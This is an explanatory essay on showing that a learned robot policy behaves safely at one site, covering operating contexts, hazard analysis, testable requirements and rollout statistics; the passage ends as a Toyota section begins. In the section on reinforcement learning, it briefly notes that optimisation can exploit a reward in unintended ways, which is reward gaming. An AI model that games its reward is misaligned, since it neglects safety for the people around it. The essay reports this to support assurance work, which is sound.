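# Showing that an AI-controlled robot behaves appropriately in a particular environment

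## What it means to show that a learned robot behaves appropriately

The older kind of industrial robot follows a program that engineers wrote, in a workspace they arranged around it. In a newer kind, a machine-learning model trained on recorded examples or simulated practice controls the robot. These robots can cope with clutter and variation that would stop a fixed program, so companies want them in places where people live and work. But anyone who uses one near people has to show that it will behave appropriately in that place, and reading the program, the traditional starting point, is no longer enough to show this.

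An inspector could almost establish how an older robot would behave from its design, because engineers foresaw the variations it would meet and wrote a response to each. A welding robot may correct its own motion from moment to moment, but a fixture holds every part in the same position, and an inspector can trace which condition triggers which response. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this joint design of robot and workspace a hallmark of classical automation. A learned policy, the trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements, cannot be traced this way. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no single parameter encodes a rule such as "slow down near the walkway".

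In an invented example, a wheeled robot arm moves plastic bins from a shelf to a conveyor in one packing bay 800 times a day, while people walk through the bay. A conventional robot would drive to stored coordinates behind a fence and fail whenever a bin sat askew. This robot has a learned policy that uses camera images, joint positions and contact-force readings to reach for the bin wherever it is.

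### Training a policy and adapting it to a site

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats learning a policy π_θ from these recordings as curve fitting. Given pairs (x₁, u₁), …, (x_N, u_N) of what the robot sensed and what the demonstrator did, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of L(π_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ), where L measures the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

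Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy controls a robot, often a simulated one, through many attempts. The developer's formula gives each step a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total. Writing that formula is hard, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit a reward in unintended ways. If the bin robot's reward counted only delivered bins, training would not reward the arm for slowing down near people.

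Vision-language-action models mostly extend imitation to many tasks. One large neural network takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "move the blue bin to the conveyor", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. Research more broadly has also moved towards demonstrations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands. Among the papers from 2023, 13 trained in simulation and 4 trained on human demonstrations. Of the 34 papers from 2025, 22 trained on demonstrations.

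A policy from a vendor or a laboratory has probably never controlled this gripper in front of this shelf. Adapting it means training it further on data from the particular machine and site. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) found that policies with broad earlier training learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that also learn from human corrections. In Sirius, an operator takes over at difficult moments, and the recorded takeovers are used in the next round of training. In HIL-SERL, corrections during reinforcement learning on real robots brought precise tasks to near-perfect success within a few hours. Adaptation makes it harder to gather evidence about a robot's behavior, because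 each round produces a different policy from the one tested earlier.

### Completing the task, avoiding harm, and being open to inspection

People who call a robot "proven" may mean that it completes its task, that it does not cause harm, or that people can find out what it did and why. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a robot can satisfy one and not another.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the bin robot does well by the count of bins, delivering 796 of its 800 in a day, but swings its arm through the walkway at head height whenever it reaches for the top row. If it is retrained to freeze whenever a person is in view, nobody gets hurt, but in a busy bay the conveyor stands idle for much of the shift. A third version delivers its bins and keeps clear of people, but one afternoon it drops a full bin beside someone's foot. If the robot kept no record of its camera images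 and commands, nobody can tell whether the gripper slipped, the policy misjudged the handle or a passer-by knocked the shelf, so nobody knows what to fix.

Experiments have measured the gap between completing a task and completing it safely. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe way to reach the goal and a more direct, unsafe one. In one task, the robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot just lifts the can, the bottle falls to the floor, but an ordinary success check still records a success because the can reaches the plate. The researchers tested four existing policies with plain instructions in 11,640 rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. About 34% of the rollouts reached the goal, but only about 10% did so without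 breaking the safety condition, so roughly 71% of the successes were unsafe.

The 71% figure is not an estimate for an ordinary packing bay, because the researchers planted a hazard in every task and worked entirely in simulation. The experiment does show that a success score can be almost uninformative about safety. Safety instructions did not fix the problem. A general reminder to work safely raised the share of safe successes only from 9.84% to 10.11%, and an exact description of the hazard lowered it to 5.91%, mainly because the policies then completed fewer tasks of any sort. The policy that least often left the scene in an unsafe final state also finished its task least often, in about 11% of rollouts. Luo and colleagues suspect that it seldom got as far as putting anything down, in which case it looked safe because it did very little.

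The figures are lower on tasks that were not designed as traps, and they depend heavily on the tasks. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that, depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of rollouts broke at least one safety property on RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated household tasks, and 3% to 27% did on another collection, LIBERO. Failed rollouts produced 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per safety-relevant situation as successful ones. Making the bin robot more competent would therefore probably make it safer, but only up to a point, since the violation rate in successful rollouts never reached zero. Some violations are also easy to miss. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows one successful rollout in which contact force spiked and subsided within a single control step, and another in which the robot shoved aside an unrelated object. Inspecting the scene afterwards might reveal the displaced object but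 not the spike.

Whether people can find out what happened depends on the whole installation, including its logs, displays and documents, and not on the robot's success rate. Finding out is harder with current policies because they are opaque. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), notes that it is difficult to tell why such a policy succeeds or fails while it is running, which hinders debugging and the choice of better training data. Engineers can assess an installation against IEEE 7001, a standard that sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups of people.

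### Why learned behaviour is hard to verify

Nobody has a complete written specification of what the robot should do. For example, the instruction "Put the bin on the conveyor" leaves open what should happen when somebody has left a cup of coffee in the bin. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too vague to state formally, while the pixels and raw sensor signals that a policy processes have no meaning that a rule could refer to. Human workers fill such gaps without noticing. *The Safety of Autonomy* gives the example of a person driving from York to London, who supplies the missing details on the way; an autonomous machine takes over those decisions without a person's understanding of the world.

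There are also too many possible inputs to list. Even a 640 by 480 pixel colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, and the robot takes in several images a second. Contact adds another difficulty, because the equations of motion change form each time a finger or gripper touches something or lets go, as Abuelsamen explains. Mathematical proof covers whole ranges of inputs at once, but the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes several newer techniques as still untried at the scale that practical robots need.

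Small changes can have disproportionate effects on a robot's behaviour. Agia writes that today's vision-language-action policies remain highly sensitive to factors including an object's shape, position and appearance, the lighting, the background and even the phrasing of an instruction, and that designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures. The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions the robot meets and those in which it was trained or tested. A robot can also cause the shift itself. In behaviour cloning, a slightly wrong movement leaves the arm somewhere the demonstrator never went, so the next action is a worse guess and the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot runs its own policy, an expert provides the right action for each state it reached, and the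 policy is retrained on the enlarged data. This reduces the shift for states that the robot visited during training, but a later change in the environment, such as a new skylight over the packing bay, can bring it back.

Tests can also miss rare events. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that someone reaches into the shelf during one in every 4,000 of the arm's moves. At 800 moves a day, that is once in a five-day week. A test of 200 ordinary moves has only about a 5% chance of including such an event. Testers can stage it, but only if they have thought of it.

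The policy and the site both keep changing. The developer retrains the policy or updates the camera software, and the operator buys shinier bins, moves the conveyor half a metre, and hires temporary staff in December who have never worked beside a robot. Each change makes the existing evidence less relevant, and it takes work to decide how much of it still applies.

Even judging a single rollout can be laborious. A computer can easily check a program's output or a proof, whereas a robot's success has to be inferred from imperfect sensors or judged by a person watching. Wan and colleagues add that rollouts on real robots take physical time, that a verdict is often needed before the task ends because one wrong action can damage something, and that a simple pass or fail doesn't show how well the robot did. They compared roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, from human judges to signals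 inside the policy itself, and found that verdicts tend to be less informative about the task when they take fewer resources and come earlier and more often.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A polished demonstration is weak evidence that a robot behaves appropriately. It proves that the machine can produce the behaviour at least once, which may be useful to an early investor. Agia distinguishes capability from reliability, and a demonstration can show only capability. The audience seldom learns how many attempts came before, who placed the bins, or what the presenters cleared out of the way. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) similarly complains that performance in ideal conditions is no evidence of performance in rare and messy ones.

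The arithmetic is unkind too. Imagine that the bin robot drops one bin in fifty, each move independent of the last. It will get through a ten-move demonstration without a single drop about 82% of the time. In the packing bay it will drop about 16 bins a day. (These figures, too, are illustrative.)

Research papers have had a milder form of the same problem. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticises the common habit of reporting a success rate, the share of rollouts that meet a success criterion, with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criterion. In Abuelsamen's survey two years later, only 70 of the 113 papers gave the number of trials behind a reported rate. The criteria also differ between papers. For grasping, one paper required the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only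 half a second in simulation. Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team took more care, comparing its policies in blind, randomised trials, which leave experimenters much less room to bias the result.

### The evidence, and the people who need it

Work on the bin robot would begin with a written description of its operating context, meaning the machine, task, place, people and conditions to which any claim about it applies. Testers would then run enough rollouts on the physical robot to report a success rate with a confidence interval, which shows how much chance could have affected the figure. Simulation and recorded data extend the tests to situations too rare or too dangerous to stage. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the system, can settle whether some narrow, precisely stated properties hold.

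Since none of this will catch every fault beforehand, engineers add a safety controller. This is separate hardware and software that can override the policy, for instance by stopping the arm when a person comes too close. A runtime monitor checks for failures and unfamiliar conditions while the robot works. When the software, the machine or the site changes, someone has to decide which evidence still applies. The results and the records that explain the robot's behaviour then go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use.

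The steps are put in order for convenience, and results from later steps can change earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues want monitoring in the field to reveal assumptions that no longer hold, so that engineers can revise their tests and proofs. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some uncertainty to remain whatever the method, because the systems and their surroundings are complex. They recommend repeated rounds of assurance that make clear how strong each claim is.

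Different people need different parts of this evidence. Suppose the bin robot halts in the middle of the bay with a full bin in the air. The developer wants the sensor data from the seconds before the halt, to reproduce the fault. The operator on shift needs to know at once whether it is safe to approach and how to make the robot lower the bin. An untrained bystander, such as a visiting lorry driver, needs a visible sign of whether the arm is about to move. If the bin falls and injures someone, an investigator will need unaltered, time-stamped records, probably months later.

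A regulator looks at the installation before any of that happens. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, met researchers in Manchester to discuss what they expect to see for autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), the workshop's report, lists these expectations. They include the assumptions behind the safety argument, the robot's behaviour in both normal and fallback modes, guarantees that human operators can step in when needed, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, so that a mistake by one does not disable the other.

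## Stating what appropriate behaviour is for one machine, task and site

Nobody can judge the evidence about a robot without a written statement of what it should do and where. A learned policy has no program to take that statement from, so somebody has to write it.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for stating what appropriate behaviour is for a particular machine, task and site. The University of York issued version 1.1 in July 2026. The procedure is meant to lead to a safety case, and its early stages define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios within it and derive requirements from them. Analysts study the robot and its surroundings together, because no human is at the controls when something unexpected happens around it.

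### Writing the operating context

The description begins with what the robot does by itself. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office delivery robot that carries parcels but relies on a person to load and unload them. The bin robot picks a bin from the shelf, carries it and sets it on the conveyor. People fill the bins, stock the shelf, clear up anything that falls and restart the robot after a stop. The rest of the operating context might look like this (all figures are invented).

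| Element | Inside the operating context | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and gripper | One wheeled arm with version 1.0 of its policy; two-finger clamp; payload 15 kg | Any other gripper, camera or policy version |
| Objects | Blue or grey plastic bins, 60 by 40 cm, evenly packed, up to 12 kg | Lids, cracked handles, glass, open liquids |
| Layout | Three-row shelf, top row at 1.6 m; conveyor 4 m away; marked walkway between them | Shelf or conveyor more than 5 cm out of place |
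| Lighting | 300 to 800 lux at the shelf | Direct sun on the shelf; emergency lighting |
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Spills, loose plastic film |
| People | Up to four adults, trained or not, who may walk past, crouch or reach into the shelf | Children; anyone on a ladder |
| Hours | Monday to Friday, 06:00 to 22:00; 800 moves a day | Nights, weekends, stocktaking |

The words "evenly packed" are there because of the gripper. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which tests whether AI models respect the limits of a particular robot body, includes a simple clamp that cannot lift objects whose off-centre weight would make them rotate out of its grip. Such a gripper may be able to lift 12 kg of folded shirts but not a 12 kg load with a motor at one end.

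It is hard to know how much detail to include. An entry that just lists "walls" hides the fact that some sensors cannot detect translucent ones, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, and "people" hides the difference between adults and children. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. The description should also cover things unrelated to the task, which in a packing bay might include a cleaner's bucket or a coat hanging from the end of the shelf.

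### Choosing the limits

A wider operating context needs more testing, because the evidence has to cover every condition it includes. As another illustration, suppose testers distinguish three loads, two bin colours, three shelf rows, three light levels and four arrangements of people, which makes 216 combinations. Including wet floors as well as dry ones makes 432, so the same number of tests gives each combination half as many. If the testers skip the new combinations, the operating context will include conditions in which nobody has checked the robot's behaviour.

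A context can also be too narrow. A claim that holds only for one packer standing still in steady light would be easy to support, but the robot would leave that context within minutes of the shift starting. Each time it did, it would have to stop or hand over to a person, which carries its own risk. Hawkins and colleagues mention that a driver took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over an autonomous car.

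The team can begin by recording what happens in the bay for a few weeks and asking the packers what the records have missed, such as the loading door that stands open all summer. It can then exclude conditions that are rare, hard to handle and possible to keep out. An exclusion has to be enforceable. A light meter can stop the robot when the sun reaches the shelf, but if the robot cannot detect a thin film of water, a shift leader has to check the floor. People seldom reach into the shelf while the arm is working, but a warning sign would not reliably stop them, so the context has to include reaching in, even if it is awkward to test.

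Limits also need a margin because sensors are noisy and slow. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a simpler working limit of 12 km/h. Similarly, the bin robot's permitted range of 300 to 800 lux should fall inside the range of light levels in which testers have tried it.

People will also use the robot outside its stated limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that regulators see difficulties when an owner repurposes a robot for tasks beyond its original safety limits, and that regulators expect evidence about foreseeable misuse by operators. If a manager has the bin robot move cardboard boxes on a busy Saturday, both the task and the conditions are outside the operating context, and none of the evidence covers that use.

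### Working out what could go wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), starts with stakeholders naming the losses they find unacceptable, such as injury, damaged goods or lost production. Analysts then list the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to one of those losses under the worst-case conditions around it. The handbook recommends listing no more than seven to ten hazards. It also warns against the word "unsafe", because a hazard should specify what to prevent. For example, analysts would write "the arm moves within reach of a person" rather than "the arm moves unsafely".

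The analysts next break the work into steps and note who or what the robot may meet at each. One bin move means driving to the shelf, then finding, gripping, lifting, carrying, lowering and releasing the bin. For every step, the analysts ask how the action could be wrong. Under STPA, they check whether harm could follow if the action is missing, happens at all, comes too early, too late or out of order, lasts too long, or stops too soon.

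Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, combined STPA with a similar method, SHARD, which prompts analysts with the words omission, commission, early, late and value. Their robot, still a prototype, has two arms that hold a patient with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers went through the procedure step by step with these prompts and rated each deviation as high, medium, low or "annoyance". Applied to the moment when the bin robot lets go of a bin, the same prompts and ratings might give:

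| The release is | Situation | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A packer tries to pull the bin out of the gripper | The arm moves while the packer is holding the bin | High |
| Made when it should not be | The arm is crossing the walkway | A full bin falls on a passer-by | High |
| Too early | One edge of the bin is off the belt and nobody is near | The bin tips and spills | Low |
| Too late | The belt is already pulling the bin | The conveyor jams and someone has to reach in | Medium |
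| Of the wrong size | The fingers open only halfway | The robot tries again while the packers wait | Annoyance |

The middle column matters most, because opening the gripper is appropriate over the belt but not over the walkway. The rating also depends on who is involved and the physical conditions. Hawkins and colleagues note that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor makes braking less effective. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a useful record includes the severity, who or what is affected, the triggering conditions and an observable signal.

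The prompts about timing proved useful in the mammography project. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing and people misreading what the system was doing, even though every component worked as intended. For instance, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient had settled. The team therefore added a requirement for a period of stability after each change of posture.

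For each decision, Hawkins and colleagues also compare what is really there with what the robot has detected. Suppose a packer is standing in the robot's path. If the robot carries on, it hits the packer whether or not its cameras detected them. If it slows down, it still hits the packer, but less hard. Stopping avoids the collision but may block the way. False detections can also cause harm. In one of their examples, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the vehicle behind hits it.

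Both methods treat a detection error as a possible cause of the hazard and leave it out of the hazard's description. This is particularly sensible for a learned policy. An analyst who writes "the robot drives on because it failed to see the packer" may never consider that the robot could detect the packer and drive on anyway.

Learned policies complicate the analysis in another way. The steps of STPA closely match the parts of a conventionally engineered system, but *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret them for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The bin robot's policy may output only a stream of finger positions, with no "release" command to examine. The analysts can define the release by what an observer would see, such as the moment the fingers stop bearing the bin's weight. This also fits the advice of Hawkins and colleagues to write top-level requirements about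 behaviour visible from outside the machine.

### Hazards that speed and force limits miss

Suppose the arm carries a 12 kg bin slowly and smoothly over the head of a packer who has crouched to tie a shoelace. The arm touches nobody and stays within its speed and force limits, but the movement is still dangerous because the grip could fail and drop the bin. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this a problem of semantic safety because it depends on what things are and how they relate. They contrast it with physical safety, which concerns collisions, falls and forces, but see the two as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, whether an action is safe depends more on context, and more time may pass between the mistake and the harm.

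AI models that control robots often get this wrong. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six current general-purpose models control of a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. They counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual harm. The models' harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. As in *SafeStage*, the tasks were hazardous by design, but the spread between models is a good reason to write these hazards down instead of relying on a policy's common sense.

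Many requirements for appropriate behaviour can be written as spatial rules. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives each held object a set of pairs (l, r), where l is something else in the scene and r is a relation to avoid, such as "above", "under" or "around". For a full bin, the set might be {(person, above), (packing-desk computer, above)}. A tester can use recorded positions to check whether the robot followed such a rule.

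Simple pairs leave things out, though. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) suggests asking what an action could harm, and how. A full cup needs different movements near electronics than an empty one, and a full bin is likewise more of a threat than an empty one. The layout also matters. Carrying water above a laptop is risky, but *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) treats it as less risky when a shelf lies between them. Some tasks can't be made safe by choosing a careful route. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first checks whether to reject a task because it could end in irreversible harm, and only then works out which spatial relations to avoid. The bin robot's requirements should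 likewise name the bins it must leave alone, such as one containing a leaking battery.

Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list every semantic constraint for a robot doing open-ended tasks, which is a strong argument for a narrow operating context. A household robot may encounter bleach, blueberries and babies, but the packing bay has one kind of container and a short list of permitted contents. A team can therefore at least try to write a complete list of constraints for the bay, and add to it after each surprise.

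### Turning vague demands into testable requirements

In STPA, the analyst inverts each entry in the analysis to get a requirement. "The gripper opens while the arm is crossing the walkway" becomes "the robot shall not open its gripper while any part of the bin is over the walkway". Hawkins and colleagues recommend fixed sentence patterns, such as "While [state], when [trigger], the robot shall [response]", because they are less ambiguous.

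Demands that come from people are usually vaguer. The operator of the packing bay might ask for a robot that "handles bins carefully". To test that, someone has to choose what to measure, a threshold, the conditions under which it applies and how confident the testers must be. "Carefully" could mean not dropping bins, not tilting them until the contents spill or not knocking them against the shelf, and each of these needs its own measure. The mammography project's first list of requirements also mixed precise demands with vague ones, including posture accurate to within 5 mm and "gentle, smooth movement".

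A requirement with a numerical limit can still be wrong. The same list required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second, which is easy to test. The hazard analysis then showed that the robot might promptly obey a command given too soon. Stefanakos and colleagues changed the requirement so that the robot acts only after the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and the one-second limit applies from then on.

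Two requirements for the bin robot will recur in later sections. Their figures are illustrative.

The first is that, within its operating context, the robot shall drop fewer than 1 bin in 200 moves, and testers must be able to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A move begins when the gripper lifts a bin off the shelf and ends when the bin stands unsupported on the belt. Any loss of grip in between counts as a drop, even if nothing breaks. At 800 moves a day, the threshold is four drops a day. The robot imagined earlier, which dropped 1 bin in 50, would fail because its drop rate is four times the threshold. A robot could pass by leaving every awkward bin on the shelf, so the operator also needs a minimum number of completed moves.

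Four drops a day may be tolerable when the result is some lost stock and a few minutes of sweeping, but would not be if the bins landed on people. This threshold therefore makes sense only alongside the rule against carrying a bin above anyone.

The second requirement concerns the stop function, which is a safety function because its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. When any part of a person comes within 1.5 metres of the moving arm or its bin, the robot shall come to a standstill within half a second. The stop function shall have fewer than 1 dangerous failure per million operating hours, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the robot unable to stop in time. Needless stops are a nuisance and belong under a separate limit.

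The distance depends on assumptions, which Hawkins and colleagues want teams to validate and write down. Someone walking briskly at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in half a second. An arm moving at no more than 1 metre a second covers at most another 0.5 metres in that time, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare. If the person lunges at 2 metres a second, no margin is left.

At 50 moves an hour, a limit of one drop in 200 moves allows one drop every four hours. The limit for the stop function is 250,000 times lower, at one failure in a million hours. The robot works about 4,000 hours a year, so that is one failure in about 250 years. Testers can count drops, but they can't wait that long for stop failures, so the evidence for the second requirement has to come mainly from the design of the safety controller and the reliability of its parts.

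### Who sets the thresholds

Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe" in their guidance, because they consider it a judgement that involves law, ethics and the risk tolerance of everyone concerned. This judgement is hard even for a familiar machine. They cite a UK Law Commission consultation on whether an autonomous car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

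When deciding who should set each threshold for the packing bay, it is reasonable to start with who bears the loss. Dropped bins mostly cost the operator money, so the operator can set that threshold after consulting the packers, who will clean up the spills. A failed stop can injure a worker or a visitor, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer should decide alone how often that may happen. The law also sets a minimum standard that they cannot agree to lower. The manufacturer has essential knowledge of what the machine can achieve, but it has an interest in a threshold that its machine will pass. All these parties should agree on the figures before the test results arrive, while nobody knows which figures would suit them.

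The operator, packers and manufacturer may still disagree. Suppose the operator wants the stopping distance cut to 0.8 metres because the conveyor keeps running empty, the packers want the robot to halt whenever anyone enters the bay, and the manufacturer will support only 1.5 metres. Choosing a figure in the middle would be a mistake, since the calculation above shows that 0.8 metres leaves no room for the arm's own movement. Changing the operating context or the task is often better. Hawkins and colleagues describe both options for conditions in which the original plan is not safe enough. The robot can keep all its functions under tighter limits, or give some of them up. Here the robot might drive more slowly while anyone is in the bay, and fetch from the top row only when the walkway is empty. If the dispute continues, the stricter figure should apply until there are records from the bay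 to inform the discussion.

The packers may object to a robot that meets every numerical requirement. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can feel unsafe without creating any hazard, for instance because people can't predict what it will do. This complaint can become a requirement too, such as that nine out of ten packers watching the arm can tell which way it is about to move. Abeywickrama and colleagues' conditions for assuring such robots include making operators responsible for their use of AI and letting people challenge risky decisions and obtain redress. In the bay, that means a packer who thinks a threshold is wrong can take the objection to a named person with the authority to stop the robot, and the objection stays on file with the requirement it concerns.

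## Testing the physical robot and counting the results

Testers can check the bin robot's first requirement, fewer than 1 drop in 200 moves, by running the installed machine and counting the drops. They should write down the whole test plan before the first rollout, because most ways of getting a flattering result involve making a choice afterwards.

### Running the test

The plan starts with the success criterion, since people watching the same rollout can disagree about whether it succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes three researchers watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured out the ice, hesitated for a few seconds, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. A criterion that specified whether the cup had to end upright would have settled the disagreement. The paper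 recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in it.

The bin robot's criterion already counts any loss of grip as a drop. Testers still have to decide whether a move counts as a failure if the stop function interrupts it because a packer walked past. Either choice may be reasonable, but they should make it before they know how many such moves there are.

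Recording only success or failure also doesn't show where the robot fails. In one test from the same paper, a policy served a pancake in only 4 of 23 rollouts. It flipped the pancake in all 23, but nearly always failed at picking it up afterwards. The researchers knew this because the evaluator answered a short list of yes-or-no questions about every rollout. For the bin robot, the list might include whether the bin touched the shelf and whether the gripper needed a second try.

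Next, the testers choose starting conditions from the operating context. The simplest fair method is to draw them at random, in the proportions in which they occur in the bay. When people who know the robot well choose for themselves, they tend to place the bins where it does well. The choice can decide the result. In a shirt-folding test, two policies with overall success rates of 72% and 80% both succeeded every time from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. After the laboratory was reorganised, one of those policies failed all 8 rollouts from arrangements in which it had succeeded 13 times out of 20. Because the researchers had matched the starting arrangements, they could suspect distribution shift rather than the placement of the shirt.

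Testing a random sample of moves gives an average drop rate, which can hide a condition where the robot often fails. Suppose that 1% of moves involve heavy bins on the top row in dim light, and that the robot drops a third of these bins and no others. Its overall rate is then one drop in 300 moves, which meets the requirement. Testers should therefore stage extra rollouts in difficult conditions and report those results separately.

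The order of the rollouts should be random too. If the robot moves all the bottom-row bins in the morning and all the top-row bins in the afternoon, nobody can separate the effect of the row from that of the afternoon sun. The evaluator should also be blind, which means not knowing which policy is running when policies are being compared. If there is only one policy to test, someone who does not know how many drops the robot is allowed can score the video.

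The testers record every rollout's starting condition, software version, video and outcome. The plan can list reasons for voiding a rollout, such as a power cut, but voided rollouts stay in the record. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) recommends releasing the outcome of each rollout along with the starting states, settings and code versions. Readers can use the individual outcomes to work out how certain a comparison is, which they cannot do from a table of averages. The testers then do the planned calculation on the planned number of rollouts.

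### From a count to a range

If the bin robot completes 18 of 20 moves, its observed success rate is 90%, but a robot with a true rate of 75% would do at least that well about one time in eleven. To account for chance, testers report a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

The exact binomial interval consists of the true rates that would not make the observed count too surprising. For *k* successes in *n* independent rollouts, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U are the solutions of

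P(X ≥ k | p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_U) = 0.025,

where the chance of exactly *i* successes at a true rate *p* is P(X = i | p) = C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* rollouts succeed. For 18 successes in 20, the interval runs from about 68% to 99%. More rollouts narrow it, but slowly.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
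| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to almost 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Other methods give similar answers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten, compared with 69% to 100% for the exact interval. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test and then updates those probabilities with the results. For 18 successes in 20, this gives a 95% range of about 70% to 97%.

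The number of rollouts matters much more than the method. *RoboLab* (2026), a collection of simulated tasks, warns that ten trials leave a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. Abuelsamen arrives at the same number of trials for physical robots, but in his survey the most common number behind a reported rate is 10.

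Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because chance affects both results. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. Matching the starting conditions reduces the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, assuming the two policies get different results in about 30% of pairs.

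### How many moves the packing bay needs

For the drop requirement, the testers only need an upper limit on the drop rate. If the true rate is *p* and the moves are independent, the chance of *n* moves without a drop is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

To bring p_max below 1 in 200, the robot has to make 598 moves without a drop. At 50 moves an hour, that takes 12 hours of ordinary work, though resetting the shelf and writing up each move would stretch the test to several days. If the plan allows one drop, the test needs about 950 moves.

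| Drops allowed | Moves needed | Chance that a robot dropping 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 76% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

A robot that drops one bin in 1,000 is five times better than the requirement, but it would still fail the shortest test almost half the time. The manufacturer of such a robot therefore has a reason to ask for the longer test.

The testers have to choose a row of the table in advance. Suppose they plan 598 moves, see one drop, and extend the test to 950 moves because the table allows one drop in that many. The robot then has two ways to pass. If its true drop rate is exactly 1 in 200, its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and would keep rising if they extended the test after each further drop.

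### Toyota's comparison of robot policies

Toyota Research Institute followed most of these practices on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, published in July 2025. A large behavior model is a policy trained on many tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team tested whether such a model, after further training on one task, would outperform a policy trained only on that task.

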